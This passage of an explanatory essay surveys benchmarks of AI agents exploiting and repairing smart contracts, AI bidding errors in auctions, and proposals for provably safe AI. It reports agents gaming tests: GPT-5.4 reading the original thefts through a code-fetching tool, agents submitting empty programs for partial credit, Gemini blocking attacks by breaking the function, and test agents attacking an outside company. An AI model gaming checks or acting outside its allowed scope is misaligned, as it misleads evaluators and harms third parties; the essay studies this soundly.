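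Xiao and colleagues therefore also ran two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws, worth 3,694 dollars in total. GPT-5's search cost 3,476 dollars, leaving a profit of only 218 dollars, and most of the contracts held little money. But the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) needed for a successful attack had fallen by 70 per cent over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of searching fell as far, the same search would make a profit of more than 2,600 dollars.

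Other tests gave less impressive results. In February 2026 OpenAI and two partners released EVMbench, on which the best agent exploited 72.2 per cent of a selection of flaws from past audits. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, suspected that the models had seen those audits in training, so they collected 22 thefts that happened after the models' release. Five agents completed no profitable attacks in 110 attempts, although in a separate detection test the best agent found 65 per cent of the flaws.

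SCONE-bench and this test both used new thefts, yet agents succeeded with 19 of 34 contracts in one and none of 22 in the other. The conditions explain at least part of the gap. SCONE-bench gave agents a fortune to start with and counted a contract as robbed if any of ten models managed it in eight attempts. Peng, Wu and Zhou made the agents obtain the necessary tokens themselves and gave no hints. (Two of the three have worked at BlockSec, a security company, which has an interest in showing that AI cannot replace auditors.)

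Engineers at the venture-capital firm a16z ran a smaller test, described in a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* They gave GPT-5.4 the addresses of 20 contracts that thieves had robbed by distorting a price, told it to look for that kind of flaw, and counted any profit above $100 as a success.

- On the first run it succeeded in 10 cases. The engineers then found that it had looked up the original thefts in the blockchain's records and used them as a guide.
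- When they cut off everything recorded after the moment of attack, it succeeded in two.
- They then wrote guidance based on the same 20 thefts, which covered every type of flaw in the set. With this help it succeeded in 14.

When the agent failed, it had found the flaw but did not turn it into a profit. In one case, the real thief had borrowed repeatedly through two cooperating contracts, but the agent assessed each market separately and concluded that the attack would be unprofitable. In another, it had the right plan but underestimated the profit and gave up. A real attacker can study past thefts but not the one being planned, so the realistic figure for this model probably lies between two and 14. Testing one model on 20 cases isn't enough to narrow that range much.

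These results go out of date quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, beat every other model the company evaluated on an updated SCONE-bench and on two harder tests of exploitation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics say GPT-5.5 does as well on a range of tests.

There is less evidence about real thieves. According to Bloomberg, investigators suspect that AI helped with the two big thefts of April 2026, one of them from KelpDAO. They infer this from how sophisticated the attacks were, which isn't proof.

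### The same AI on both sides

If defenders have the same AI, it matters whether AI repairs contracts as well as it robs them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, tested both, using 541 past thefts. For the attacks, they told the agents what type of flaw to exploit and which function contained it. The score was the share of the original thief's profit that the agent managed to take, and the best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, averaged 43.7 per cent over 200 contracts. For the repairs, agents also received the record of the original attack. A repair counted only if it stopped that attack and let past honest transactions through. The same agent managed this for 23.4 per cent of 94 contracts. (One table in the paper gives the older GPT-5.2 a slightly higher score of 24.5, but another gives it 17.5.)

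| Model | Repairs that stopped the attack | Repairs that also kept normal use working |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.3% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Gemini stopped nearly every attack, apparently by making the function unusable for everybody.

The scores of 43.7 and 23.4 do not show that attackers are twice as good as defenders, because the contracts were different and an attacker who took half the money got half the credit, while a repair got all or nothing. In *Beyond Copying*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found almost no gap between attack and repair. They rebuilt 203 past cases and changed the conditions for reaching each flaw, for example by requiring users to register first, so that a copied attack would fail while the flaw remained. Six models, none from OpenAI or Anthropic, had an hour for each task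 in a sample of these cases. Their success rates ranged from 27.9 to 65.2 per cent for attacks and from 32.5 to 62.3 per cent for repairs. The best-scoring model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, cost just over 20 cents per attack or repair task.

Defenders also have a cost advantage before launch because they need to search only their own contract, while GPT-5 had to search 2,849 to find two flaws. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of finding a particular flaw, 50 runs would miss it only about once in 200 times and cost about $60 at $1.22 a run. Running the model more times does not help if it has no chance of finding the flaw, and a better model could still find it later.

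After a contract launches, defenders often cannot act on the flaws they know about. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in CyberChainBench were of a type that lets the owner replace the code. In the SCONE-bench project, the agents found two new flaws before any thief did. The developers of one contract did not reply to a warning, and an anonymous volunteer rescued the money. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other, and a thief used its flaw to take about 1,000 dollars four days after the agents found it.

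A company that builds a powerful model can give defenders a head start. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to a small group of large technology companies so they could test it on their own products, and major banks have since started testing it, according to Bloomberg. But the engineers who ran a16z's test were still waiting for access in late April, so not every defender gets the head start.

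### Mistakes inside the rules and moves outside them

The older language models that Zhu and colleagues studied underbid in second-price auctions, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini made no errors. Claude Sonnet 5 also bid exactly its value until the experimenters reworded the payment rule to call the highest rival bid the bidder's "price to win". The auction was the same, but the model's average error rose to $8.70, on values of up to $49.

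In 145 of its written plans, mostly under this wording, the model had worked out the best bid for a first-price auction. With three bidders, that bid is two thirds of the bidder's value, so a bidder with a value of 30 bids 20. If all three bidders made this mistake, the seller's average price would fall from 24.50 to about 16.33 dollars. A bidding ring might pay as little, but these bidders would do so without any agreement.

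Such errors seem to shrink as models improve or think for longer. Khaleti and Tavakoli (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, tested six small open models in auctions, including some where the winner pays its own bid. In one set of these auctions, with reasoning fixed at 768 tokens, wrong answers cost the models 7 to 17 per cent of what an exact calculator would have earned. With up to 4,096 tokens, five of the six closed at least 91 per cent of the gap between a model that did no reasoning and the calculator.

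Agents also acted in ways their testers had not intended. GPT-5.4 read the answers in a16z's test because the tool for fetching source code could also fetch later transactions. An early version of CyberChainBench gave partial credit to any attack program that compiled, so agents submitted empty programs. In July 2026, AI agents being tested attacked an outside company.

These cases involve several models, so they do not show that a single agent can bid badly in an auction and still be good at breaking out of it. But finding an unguarded tool does not require understanding a payment rule, so a designer who sees AI agents bid badly in a trial cannot conclude that they would be equally bad at finding unmodelled actions.

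### Proving the AI safe instead

Some researchers want to prove things about the AI system itself. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that no system, however intelligent, can do what a proof shows to be impossible. They proposed that AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets its requirements, and that a much simpler program check the proof. They also proposed hardware that enforces such requirements.

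*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors including Tegmark and Omohundro, divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

Suppose Ada uses an AI agent to bid for her. The world model might limit the agent to submitting bids and set the winner's price at the second-highest bid. The specification might require that the agent never spend more than 100. The verifier then proves that the agent stays within that limit in every situation the model allows.

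The usual objection is that the world model is the weak point. Let ε be the proven limit on the chance of harm if the model is right, and δ the chance that the real world does something the model excludes. The proof then guarantees only that

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in 100, the guarantee only limits the chance of failure to about one in 100, and a stronger proof would barely improve it. Nobody can calculate δ from inside the model, and δ isn't fixed, because an agent that searches for profit may seek out situations the model leaves out. KelpDAO's contract released money exactly as its code specified, but the message that triggered the release was false. A world model for a whole market would have to include the software libraries, the clerks and the courts.

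Supporters can reply that a model can allow a wide range of behaviour and require safety across all of it without predicting everything, much as Grace's contract protects her without listing Hugo's actions. Restricting the agent can also make the model smaller. If Ada's agent runs on an isolated machine that can send only one number, the model can leave out most of the world. This reduces δ but also makes the agent less useful, because it can no longer research the item or negotiate.

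The proposal could make AI systems safer for the people who deploy them, but even a perfect proof about Ada's agent would not protect the seller from a rival agent whose owner had skipped the proof. The auction house could admit only agents with proofs, but it would have to check which program each bidder is really running. Special hardware would help with that check. Even then, Ben could use a different AI on an ordinary computer to plan a bribe.

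### What would settle the question

Researchers could measure how many more flaws extra searching uncovers. They would let AI agents attack a working copy of a deployed system on a fixed budget, fix everything the agents found, then repeat the search with ten times the budget, then a hundred times, and later with a newer model. In each round they would count the new flaws, including any that the repairs introduced. If the count fell towards zero, and a newer model found nothing either, defenders who searched hard enough could expect to finish. If each round found about as many flaws as the one before, defenders would have to keep searching for as long as the system held money.

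The comparison should include a small system, such as a verified program for a second-price auction, and a large one, such as a lending market that relies on outside prices. Flaws might run out in the small system but not in the large one. Designers would then have a reason to keep mechanisms small, even when a larger one would be more efficient in theory.

The researchers should also list every assumption behind the system's proofs before the agents start. If most successful attacks broke a listed assumption, designers could concentrate on guarding those assumptions. If most broke an assumption nobody had thought to list, better proofs would do little against a more capable adversary.
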